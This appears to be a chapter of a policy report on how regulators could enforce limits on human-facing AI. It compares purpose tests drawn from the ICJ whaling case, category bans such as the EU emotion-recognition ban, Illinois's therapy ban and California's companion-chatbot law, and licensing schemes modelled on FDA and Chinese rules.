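Japan argued at first that the International Court of Justice should ask only whether its decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. The Court held instead that whether a state's whaling is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception." It asked first whether Japan's program involved scientific research, and then whether the program's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its decision.

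The judges declined to define scientific research, to judge whether Japan's objectives were important, or to decide whether the program was the best way to pursue them. Those questions might have made the case fail. The judges also set aside officials' private motives. A government may want to keep its whaling fleet employed, provided that the research objectives alone justify the number of whales it kills. Japan could also sell the meat, as long as it was not killing extra whales to fund the research.

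The Court then found that Japan could not point to any study of whether non-lethal methods could do part of the work. The objectives of JARPA II overlapped heavily with JARPA's, which made it hard to see why the new program needed twice as many minke whales. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing JARPA's results. The judges thought this supported Australia's claim that the priority was to keep whaling "without any pause."

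Japan's researchers calculated that to detect a certain decline in the pregnancy rate, they needed 663 minke whales a year over six years, or 87 a year over twelve. They chose six years for minke whales but twelve for the other two species. The Court found little explanation for choices that had such a large effect on the catch, though it didn't say that either period was scientifically better. Even the expert Japan called thought that funding had influenced the sample sizes, but he saw nothing wrong with that.

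Practice had also drifted away from the plan. The whalers took no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and after the first year they fell far short of the minke target. Japan kept the same targets and objectives, while saying that it could get useful results from the smaller catch. If so, it was hard to see why the targets were so high. After about 3,600 minke whales, Japan cited two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the program's objectives. (The Institute of Cetacean Research's *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017) is the permit holder's own account of the research.)

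The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that JARPA II involved broadly scientific activities but that its permits were not "for purposes of" science. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for that program.

#### What followed

Japan skipped one Antarctic season and then returned with a new research program. Its catch of about 334 minke whales a season was far below the old target, but above the 103 and 251 taken in the last two seasons before the ruling. The order covered only JARPA II, and the Court had declined to forbid unscientific permits in general because the convention already did so. Japan appears to have designed the new program to fall just within the legal limit, although no court decided whether it did. In 2019 Japan left the convention and resumed commercial whaling closer to home, and the IWC lists no Japanese catch in the Antarctic from then through 2022.

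### Judging an AI system by its design

A regulator could examine the relabeled assistant in much the same way, without defining engineering or proving what the seller intended. It could ask why an engineering tool needs training in emotional conversation, whether the seller considered a narrower design, and what the seller did after learning that many users were asking about their relationships. If the seller had no good answers, it would be in roughly the same position as Japan.

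The test would be less effective against the in-house model. It exposes features that the stated purpose can't explain, and a developer could easily explain a general model as a research tool, since developers have used such models to prove major theorems. A narrower model might have worked as well, but a court that followed the whaling judgment wouldn't require the best possible design. The coding assistant would probably pass too, because guessing what a programmer means is a reasonable part of its job.

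The Court also had far better evidence than an AI regulator could expect. Governments must report their permits to the IWC, Japan had submitted a detailed research plan, and both sides could compare that plan with the number of whales it killed. A mandate that relied on a purpose test would need similar paperwork, with developers filing a system's purpose and design before training it and reporting afterward how people used it. A firm could still lie, but it would have to invent a consistent account of the whole project, which is more work than renaming a product.

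Even with this evidence, the process was slow. Australia filed its case in May 2010, more than four years after JARPA II began, and the Court ruled in March 2014. Japanese whalers killed another 791 Antarctic minke whales while the case was pending, by the IWC's count. The Court never ruled on JARPA, under which whalers had killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years.

Delay on this scale would undo the deterrence in the earlier example. If the €350 million were a yearly gain, the firm would make €1.4 billion over four years of litigation. That equals the fine, so a firm certain to lose would still break even. A regulator could prevent this by suspending the product during the case or by increasing the fine with each year of violation.

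With AI, a late finding may also come too late to undo the harm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI development between two rival countries. In an illustrative scenario, if the country that is behind cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it cheated two years later, it would need less than six, because both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause. This leaves less time to respond to cheating, so deterring it takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's example that happens after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

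## Bans on categories of product

A category ban forbids one kind of product or practice, such as AI therapists or software that reads workers' emotions, and leaves the rest of AI alone. To enforce it, an official finds a product in an app store or on a company's website, opens an account, records what the product does and compares that with the law's wording. The official doesn't need to see the model's weights or training data. A protein model would never attract the official's attention under such a ban, however much computing power its developer used.

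How much a ban achieves depends on how the law defines the category. A law can define AI therapy by function, which covers any system that treats people's mental troubles, whatever its seller calls it, or by stated purpose, which covers only systems sold as therapy. A ban can also apply only to certain users, usually children. Real statutes mix these approaches. None of the laws discussed here is designed to confine AI to technical work, but each restricts something that a technical-only mandate would also restrict.

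### Emotion recognition at work

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain AI practices throughout the Union. Article 5(1)(f), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, forbids "the use of AI systems to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions. It also forbids placing such systems on the market or putting them into service "for this specific purpose." Systems intended "for medical or safety reasons" are exempt. According to Compliance Kit's guide for companies, *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, the ban has applied since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

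Sellers could relabel a banned product most easily under the safety exception. *AI & the Workplace*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists monitoring employees' faces in meetings to see how engaged they are as a forbidden use, and detecting tiredness in drivers as an allowed one. The same camera and much of the same software could do both. A seller of "safety monitoring" for meeting rooms would have trouble explaining what the danger was, and a court could ask about that, much as the judges in the whaling case did. A seller of monitoring for trucks and warehouses could explain the danger easily, because tired workers cause accidents, so a regulator would have to find out whether managers were also using the recordings to see who was resentful.

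A firm can also redesign its product to avoid the ban. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only when four conditions all hold, so a firm needs to avoid only one of them. According to an online briefing by Agent Scout (2026), the ban covers emotions that a system infers from biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or of behavior such as typing rhythm, but not emotions it infers from the content of text. An employer that may not infer emotions from faces on a video call could therefore infer them from the transcript. This gap would be serious in a technical-only mandate because language models are good at inferring what people feel from what they write.

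The ban works better for systems that nobody sells, because it covers use as well as sale. An employer breaks the law if it builds its own emotion detector and tries it on staff, or if it has a general assistant infer their emotions from video. But the ban covers only this practice, so it would not stop the in-house model from predicting its overseers' decisions without inferring emotions from their faces.

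#### The prohibition added in July 2026

The EU extended Article 5 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* describes the new provisions as a ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and on AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The EU's two legislative bodies adopted the package on July 8, 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, and it entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. The bans began to apply on December 2, 2026, too recently to have any enforcement record.

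Bans by function should work best when the category depends on what the system produces and the product is easy to recognize, as with nudification apps. Calling such an app a "photo editor" doesn't change the images it produces. Most human-facing systems produce ordinary conversation, which is harder to classify. An inspector who reads a sympathetic reply about a divorce has to decide whether it is therapy, companionship or politeness.

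### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, or WOPR Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0054*), took effect on August 1, 2025. Under the Act, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy by its function, as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. This definition is broad because many things improve people's mental health.

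The exceptions narrow it again. The Act does not apply to religious counseling, to peer support, or to self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy." The last exception turns on what the seller claims. A firm that calls its chatbot a "wellness" or "coaching" tool stops advertising therapy and can argue that the chatbot is self-help material. The state could reply that a program that answers each user individually isn't "material" at all, and that the firm still provides therapy under another name. The Act doesn't settle this. According to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025), wellness apps such as the meditation guide Calm are not banned. (Medical-device law has a similar exemption for wellness products.)

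Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and similar support, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or "detect emotions or mental states." The last prohibition comes close to a ban on human modeling, but it binds only licensed professionals. A company that doesn't offer therapy can still sell a general assistant that estimates a user's mood.

#### Two app makers

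The app makers Ash and Earkick reacted in opposite ways. Within a week of the Act taking effect, Ash, which marketed itself as "the first AI designed for therapy," was blocking people in Illinois from setting up a profile. AEI, a conservative think tank, quotes Ash's notice to them: "we've decided not to operate in Illinois."

Earkick kept its chatbot available in Illinois but changed how it described it. Fortune (2025) reported that Stephan, who runs the app, had at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist. The company adopted the word after users began using it in reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. Stephan called the Illinois law "very muddy," and nearly two months after the ban began, Earkick dropped therapy and medical terms again.

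This is fairly clear evidence of relabeling, although the company had used the cautious wording before the ban, so it may have thought it more accurate. Stephan maintained that "we're not diagnosing," according to Fortune, but that isn't enough under the Act, which also covers treating or improving mental health. Earkick had adopted the word "therapist" because it brought in customers, and presumably lost some by dropping it, but this was still much cheaper than leaving the state or rebuilding the chatbot.

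Ash's withdrawal from Illinois was real compliance, since people there lost access to the product. But it may be little guide to how companies would respond to a national mandate. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, so a company can leave it and keep nearly all its customers. A company that faced the same ban everywhere would have to close to comply, so relabeling its product would be more attractive.

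#### Penalties and enforcement

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. The Act doesn't define a violation, so the deterrent effect depends almost entirely on how officials count them. Suppose an app has 20,000 subscribers in the state who each pay $60 a year, or $1.2 million in total. The maximum fine is less than 1% of a year's revenue if selling the app counts as one violation, but $200 million if each subscriber counts as a separate one.

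The best-documented effects of the Act are the decisions of firms like Ash and Earkick, not fines. Quartz (2026) reports that Texas and Pennsylvania went after chatbot companies without a ban, using decades-old consumer-protection and medical-licensing rules. These laws are useful against a chatbot that poses as a licensed therapist, because the false claim is itself the offense, but less useful against one that gives the same advice without claiming to be licensed.

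### Companion chatbots in California

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots rather than banning them, but a ban could use its definition, which makes the seller's description less important. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a companion chatbot as a system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs." Because the definition refers to what the system is capable of, a company can't escape it by denying that it intended companionship. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that purpose is not the determining factor for a chatbot outside the exemptions.

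SB 243's exemptions depend partly on a bot's purpose. The law excludes a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research, or technical assistance. It also excludes video-game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

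"Technical assistance" is almost the line that a technical-only mandate needs, and "customer support" or "productivity" would be the easiest label for a seller to adopt. But the exemption depends on use, and it covers only products used solely for exempt purposes. A seller can call a relabeled assistant engineering support, but it loses the exemption once customers talk to it about their marriages. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* describes the same wording as a problem for ordinary businesses, since it could cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. That concern is reasonable, because a shop cannot easily stop a lonely customer from chatting with its returns bot, although a filter would help.

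The list of exemptions grew as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version excluded only customer-service bots, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments exempted smart speakers and video games and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result. A firm that gets its product exempted while legislators are still drafting the law doesn't need to relabel it later. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

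SB 243 relies on users for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This partly solves the observation problem, because the person who sues has a record of the conversation. But users who are happy with a forbidden companion have no reason to sue, and they might be the majority under a technical-only mandate.

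The law is a poor test of how hard firms would try to escape a ban, because a company can comply at little cost and keep its product. An operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, keep and publish a protocol for conversations about suicide, and give known minors extra protection, including a reminder every three hours to take a break.

### The GUARD Act and bans for minors

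The *GUARD Act*, a US Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and others in October 2025, would ban AI companions for people under 18. The first version defined an AI companion as a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. A company could dispute that it had designed its chatbot for these purposes. The second version defines an AI companion by the chatbot's behavior instead.

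The amended version defines the category by how a chatbot behaves. The chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user. It must also show persistent affection, engage with "emotional disclosures from the user," or present a lasting persona as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. An inspector could check most of this by talking to the chatbot for a few days, but some borderline cases would remain uncertain. EFF, a digital-rights group, acknowledged that the new definition was narrower but argued that it could still cover customer-service systems, many of which now recognize and respond to emotions.

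Both versions exempt a system that gives only limited, contextual replies and can't discuss much beyond "a narrow specified purpose." To qualify, the seller has to make the service unable to do other things, so a label doesn't help. The cheapest way to meet this requirement is again the topic filter.

Other amendments narrowed the Act's coverage and the Attorney General's powers. The first version covered anyone who owned, operated or made available a chatbot to people in the United States. The amended text, published by GovInfo, covers only those who make one "publicly available to end consumers." It raises the maximum civil penalty from $100,000 to $250,000 per violation but drops a clause that gave the Attorney General subpoena power for investigations. It also forbids the Attorney General to add requirements the Act doesn't expressly authorize, which would make it harder to close any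 loophole firms found.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill went onto the Senate calendar on May 11 but does not appear to have received a floor vote. In November, Hawley and Richard Durbin were trying to pass a different child-safety measure, on lawsuits against online platforms, as part of the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). The GUARD Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January.

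New York's legislature has passed a similar ban. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that bill S 9051 bans companies from offering companion chatbots to minors and sets fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

A company can easily respond to an audience ban by declaring its product "for adults only" and asking users for their date of birth. The GUARD Act does not accept a birth date as sufficient proof of age. But even a perfectly enforced audience ban would do little for the purposes of a technical-only mandate, because the company would keep the product, the adult customers and the model. There may be good reasons to protect children from companions, but the safety argument against human modeling applies to the system regardless of who uses it.

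### Advertising and visibility

The main argument for category bans is that a seller can't hide from the regulator and still find customers. A developer can keep its training data secret and move its chips, but a company that sells companionship has to advertise. Monitoring therefore takes few resources, and journalists, competitors and parents can do some of it. For example, anyone could see what Ash was offering, and it left Illinois without documented resistance.

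The argument is weaker when businesses sell to other businesses. A vendor of software for assessing job applicants can pitch it to personnel departments in private meetings, under contracts that forbid the buyers to discuss it. There may be only a few dozen buyers, and the applicants may never learn that a system assessed them. A regulator would probably depend on a whistleblower or an audit, so the ban would be about as hard to monitor as a company's internal safety practices. Article 5 partly compensates by making the employer liable too, so an inspector can start with either the vendor or the employer. The amended GUARD Act would not cover a private sale to an employer. This matters because systems that assess or influence people are also human-facing, and many of them are not part of a consumer product.

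Bans on categories of product are also hard to apply to general assistants, which can perform a banned function without being advertised for it. People who already have ChatGPT on their phones don't need to find it by searching for "therapist." CLEAR's *Regulation of AI therapy apps* reports critics' complaint that generic chatbots not explicitly sold as therapy remain largely unregulated. Ash made a similar complaint in its notice to Illinois users, and the point seems right, although Ash had an obvious interest in making it. Popular Science's *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* predicted that people would keep asking general chatbots for help amid a shortage of therapists.

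An inspector can easily check how a general assistant responds by describing a panic attack to it and saving the reply. Proving that the company broke the law is harder, because the reply may be therapy, self-help material or just an answer to a question. Responsibility is also harder to assign on platforms where users create their own characters. The Consumer Federation of America led a complaint to regulators in every state alleging that therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio impersonated licensed therapists and supplied made-up license numbers. The characters were easy to find, but the platforms could try to blame whoever had created them.

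Firms also advertise a product's purpose openly partly because doing so has usually not harmed them. Once a law penalizes a word, firms have a reason to stop using it, as Earkick did, and the regulator loses the signal it relied on. A ban by stated purpose therefore falls hardest on specialists that are open about what they sell. It may even send their customers to general assistants, which contain at least as much knowledge about people and have many more users, and this would work against the aim of a technical-only mandate.

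### Borrowing the wording for a mandate

Suppose a legislature used each of these wordings in a complete ban for users of all ages. None of the bans would cover the protein model. The table gives the most likely result for the other test cases.

| Borrowed wording | Coding assistant | Relabeled assistant | In-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU emotion ban | Allowed | Allowed, except for reading workers' or students' emotions from biometric data | Covered for that use only |
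| Illinois therapy ban | Allowed | Probably allowed if the seller makes no therapy claims | Not covered |
| SB 243 definition | Allowed while users keep to technical work | Probably banned once users treat it as company | Not covered |
| Amended GUARD definition | Allowed if it avoids emotional conversation | Banned unless filtered | Not covered |

The California and GUARD wordings come closest to separating the two assistants, because they depend on how a service behaves or how people use it. Both would push the seller of the relabeled assistant to install a working filter, which a regulator could test from an ordinary account. The public could no longer use the assistant for advice, but the model behind the filter would not change. If the seller withdrew the assistant instead, none of the American wordings would stop it from giving the unfiltered version to its own staff.

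## Licenses for systems that deal with people

A license requirement bars anyone from deploying a system until a government office approves it. The applicant has to supply the evidence, whereas under a ban a firm may sell a product until an official shows that it belongs to a forbidden category. The approval can also carry conditions for as long as the product is on sale.

Licensing makes delay hurt the applicant, which earns nothing while it waits and so has a reason to answer questions quickly. Japan's whalers, by contrast, kept hunting while their case was pending. Licensing also makes violations simpler to prove, because an inspector needs to show only that a product requires a license and that its seller doesn't have one.

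The first of those can still be hard to show. If a seller insists that its assistant is an engineering tool and so needs no license, the same dispute over relabeling arises at an earlier stage.

### From trigger to withdrawal

The law must first define which systems require a license. It could borrow the wording of California's companion-chatbot law or the amended GUARD Act. The protein model would need no license. The coding assistant might need only a short declaration that it declines personal conversation. The seller of the relabeled assistant would have to change it to decline such conversation and make the same declaration, or apply for a license.

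The applicant would identify the underlying model, the provider's instructions and filters, and the expected users. It should also explain how the product makes money, since a firm whose companion product earns by the hour has a reason to keep people talking. The office could ask which narrower designs the applicant considered, as in a test based on the whaling judgment, and inspectors could later compare the answers with the firm's conduct.

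Some licensing tests are easy, such as checking whether a filter holds when a user rewords a request. Measuring how far a system can change people's minds is harder, because it requires trials with human subjects and a pass mark that nobody has agreed on. The purpose of the license depends largely on that pass mark. If it is based on harm to users, most well-behaved assistants will pass, and the scheme will protect consumers without limiting human modeling. If it is based on the ability to predict and influence people, few current general models would pass, and the license would effectively ban the rest, with more paperwork than an outright ban.

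An applicant might also submit a tamer version of its system than the one it sells. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them, which researchers helped expose by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A licensing office would need to repeat its tests on the public product, using accounts the firm can't identify as the office's.

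After approval, the firm might have to keep logs, report serious incidents, admit inspectors and ask permission before making major changes. Logs of people's conversations with an AI companion are extremely private, so a legislature might require samples and summaries instead of a full archive. Frequent updates also pose a problem, because a new version may behave differently from the one that passed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly solves this for medical devices by letting a manufacturer describe expected changes in its application, along with how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

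If the firm breaks the conditions, the office can suspend or revoke the license. A provider can shut down a chatbot on its own servers within hours, much faster than a manufacturer can recall a physical device. But the developer keeps the weights, and if it has already published them, revocation doesn't affect the copies.

### How intended use decides what the FDA reviews

The FDA's system for medical devices is the most developed American precedent. Makers of the riskiest devices must show that the devices are safe and effective before selling them. Makers of most moderate-risk devices instead notify the agency and show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers also have continuing duties, and the FDA can inspect factories and withdraw approvals.

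Whether a product is a device usually depends on its intended use. The statute covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. FDA regulations let the agency infer intent from a product's design and distribution as well as from the seller's claims. For software, though, those claims matter a great deal, because the same program can often serve a medical purpose or an everyday one.

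In 2016 Congress made the claims matter more by excluding software from the definition of a device if its intended use is to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under the FDA's current guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), the agency also "does not intend to examine" any low-risk wellness product to decide whether it is a device or whether it meets the requirements for devices. A seller that qualifies avoids premarket review, registration, and the rules on manufacturing quality and reporting injuries. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that wellness software is outside the definition by statute, while other wellness products rely on the agency's choice not to enforce the requirements.

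The FDA's own examples show how close the two sides of the line can be.

| Acceptable as a wellness claim | Not a general wellness claim |
|---|---|
| Promotes relaxation or manages stress | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Encourages healthy eating | Treats an eating disorder, such as anorexia |
| Assists with weight-loss goals | Treats or diagnoses obesity |
| Improves concentration or problem-solving | Diagnoses or treats autism (for a computer game) |

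A seller can even name a disease if it words the claim carefully. The FDA accepts software that tracks a user's sleep, work and exercise and that, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety." To stay outside the review under this part of the policy, a seller must say its product "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" a condition. The maker of an app that coaches anxious people could keep the same code and move the app from one column of the table to the other by rewriting its store page, much as Earkick did in response to the Illinois therapy ban.

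The FDA's 2026 guidance withdraws wellness status from any of these products that measure the body without piercing the skin if their labeling, advertising, user interface or functionality includes treatment guidance or refers to specific diseases. This fits awkwardly with the permission to mention anxiety. Covington found a few ambiguities in the revision that may be hard to apply in practice, and this looks like one of them.

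An agency can also move the boundary. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes wearable trackers, over a feature that estimated blood pressure, and rejected the company's claim that it was a wellness feature. Under FDA guidance issued six months later, a wrist-worn device can report blood pressure as a wellness product if the values are validated and the seller makes no medical claims. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) attributes the wider policy to a shift in the agency's thinking about what counts as low risk. The shift may have good medical reasons, but for an AI license it is a warning that an agency can largely undo a restriction through guidance, without a vote in Congress.

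The low-risk test is also little help with chatbots. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or uses a technology that may endanger people without specific controls. A conversation that makes a lonely person dependent might meet the last condition, but the FDA's examples, such as lasers and radiation, are all physical. A license for human-facing AI would need its own account of risk, and it should require sellers to prove what their products cannot do before they receive an exemption. Otherwise, sellers could avoid the license by labeling their products "engineering support," as they can now with "wellness."

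### China's rules for human-like AI

China has come closer to regulating human-facing AI as a category. On April 10, 2026, five government agencies published the final Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic (human-like) AI Interaction Services, which took effect on July 15. *China's new AI rules*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, links the measures to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among minors and older people. China's earlier generative AI rules dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data.

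The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft covered services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with the public in China. That definition excludes a protein model, a coding assistant that sticks to code, and any system a company keeps for its own staff. The final measures still focus on emotion. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* describes the regulated businesses as providers of "emotional interaction services." As with California's definition, a company could not take a companion outside the definition just by relabeling it.

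A provider must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial branch of the internet regulator before launch. It must do so again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The second assessment is sensible because a product can change a lot after approval. The thresholds are fairly easy to check, since app-store rankings and web traffic roughly indicate a service's size, although the exact count comes from the provider.

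These duties are weaker than a full license, because the provider assesses its own service and is only required to report. Still, a regulator that receives the report before launch can object before anyone uses the service. The duties also differ in purpose from a technical-only mandate. China wants to make human-like services safer and explicitly wants the industry to develop, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. A provider that satisfies the regulator can keep a model with excellent knowledge of people.

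A separate Chinese rule could apply earlier in development. Latham & Watkins describes ethical-review measures of March 20, 2026, which require organizations to set up ethics committees and conduct reviews if their AI activities may pose ethical risks. Certain high-risk activities that affect human behavior, emotions or health also need an expert review. Because these requirements depend on the activity and not on a public launch, they might cover a persuasion experiment that never becomes a product.

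### American proposals for approval before release

In the United States, the main proposals for approval before release apply to dangerous models, whatever their subject. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced models to complete a federal safety evaluation before using them in interstate or foreign commerce (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

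Something like a license then emerged without a statute. In 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the Trump administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this established a practice of government approval for frontier releases. The review under Executive Order 14409 is formally voluntary. In August a group of Democratic senators complained about its opaque standards, according to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Under such standards, a firm has to seek approval without knowing the requirements.

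Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the bill targets "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it a full licensing regime, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would test the models. Like the GUARD Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, so Schiff will probably have to reintroduce it.

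The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

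*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Maloy, the draft's one Republican sponsor, as saying that developers should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system is widely used. This is a fair summary of why licenses put the burden of proof on the applicant. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once.

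A license based on danger fits a technical-only mandate badly. Hashim and colleagues also report that the National Security Agency had just urged immediate upgrades to cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model that finds weaknesses in encryption is doing mathematics, which a technical-only mandate would allow but a danger-based office might well stop. Conversely, the relabeled assistant may fall below the office's threshold for review if it runs on a model well behind the leaders, even though it gives intimate advice to millions of people. The two kinds of license could share staff and procedures but would need separate triggers and tests.

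Either kind of license would depend on the office's resources. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a pre-release review run through CAISI and finds that such a review is only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. There are far more human-facing products than frontier models, so an office that licensed all of them would probably need private assessors. It would then have to stop applicants from shopping around for a lenient one.

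### What a licensing office can see

A few companies control much of how consumer products reach customers. The law could require app stores to check for a license before listing a companion app, and advertising platforms to check before running its ads. This would cost the government little, but apps offered on ordinary websites would avoid the app store check.

Payment controls are a second way to enforce licenses. A 2006 US law requires banks and card networks to maintain procedures for blocking payments to unlawful gambling sites, and a similar law could block payments to unlicensed AI companions. It would not reach free services. It would work best against services that sell only companionship, because a payment for a general assistant does not show whether the customer discussed circuit boards or a divorce.

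The office can also make test purchases. Suppose the relabeled assistant's filter lets through a share $q$ of attempts to get personal advice. If the attempts are independent, the probability that an inspector gets at least one forbidden reply in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.02$, 150 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one leak. A license would presumably tolerate an occasional slip, so the office would also have to estimate how often the system leaks. Distinguishing a 2% leak rate from a permitted 1% takes roughly 800 attempts, if the office accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a compliant firm and a 20% risk of missing a violation. A simple program can send that many requests in a day.

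This makes the behavior of a public service one of the more observable things that a mandate could regulate.

### Resale and tools for other businesses

The office can see less when a developer sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its model. A startup can rent a general model, write a page of instructions that gives it a name and an affectionate personality, and sell the result as a companion. The office can find the app but may not know whose model it uses. A middleman that resells several developers' models makes the connection even harder to trace. If the office closes the app, the startup can return under a new name with the same instructions.

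One remedy is to make suppliers check their customers. US drug law requires manufacturers and wholesalers to deal only with authorized trading partners, so a pharmacy without a license should have trouble getting stock. A mandate could likewise require AI developers to confirm that a customer has a license before letting it build a human-facing service. But while a medicine is the same product in every shipment, customers can use the same API to generate code or to offer people comfort. To tell these uses apart, the developer would have to inspect its customers' traffic, and many customers pay for confidentiality.

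Tools that businesses use on the public are harder to find. An insurer's software might listen to a call, predict what will stop the customer from canceling, and write the next sentence for an employee to read aloud. The customer uses no app and pays nothing for the software, and a test caller would hear a human voice. The software is still human-facing, because it exists to influence people.

An AI licensing office would do better here by working with existing regulators. Insurers, banks and hospitals already need licenses and undergo inspections, so their regulators could ask which systems they use on customers and share the answers with the office. For less regulated businesses, the office would still depend on whistleblowers. The in-house model is a more basic problem, because a license to serve the public doesn't apply to a developer that serves only itself.

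### Large firms and the cost of approval

Critics of licensing argue that it protects the largest companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once advocated licenses for powerful models. A company may support licensing because it believes in it, but it costs small providers more per user. If an application costs $2 million, a provider with ten million users pays 20 cents per user, while one with 20,000 users pays $100. Large firms can also lend experts to the office that writes the tests, and those experts will naturally think of tests their employers' products can pass.

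The usual reply is to set duties in tiers, as Aguirre proposed for different levels of capability. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, used cumulative tiers, in which each higher tier has all the duties of the ones below it (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A supporter of the bill quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, said that tying coverage to substantial AI research spending would spare smaller innovators.

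Licenses for systems that deal with people would be better tiered by the number of users and the kind of relationship than by research spending. Research spending is a reasonable basis for a bill about frontier models, but a startup that rents a model and sells companionship has hardly any research budget. Under such tiers, a small tutoring service might file a declaration and accept random tests, while a companion with millions of users would need a full application.

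Operators could get around user thresholds with a new form of relabeling, such as running a dozen companions with 90,000 users each. The office could combine the user counts of all services that share an owner or an underlying model, but it would need the developer's records. Tiers also leave the firms with the fewest users under the least supervision, and those firms may have the most to gain from a product that is hard to stop using.

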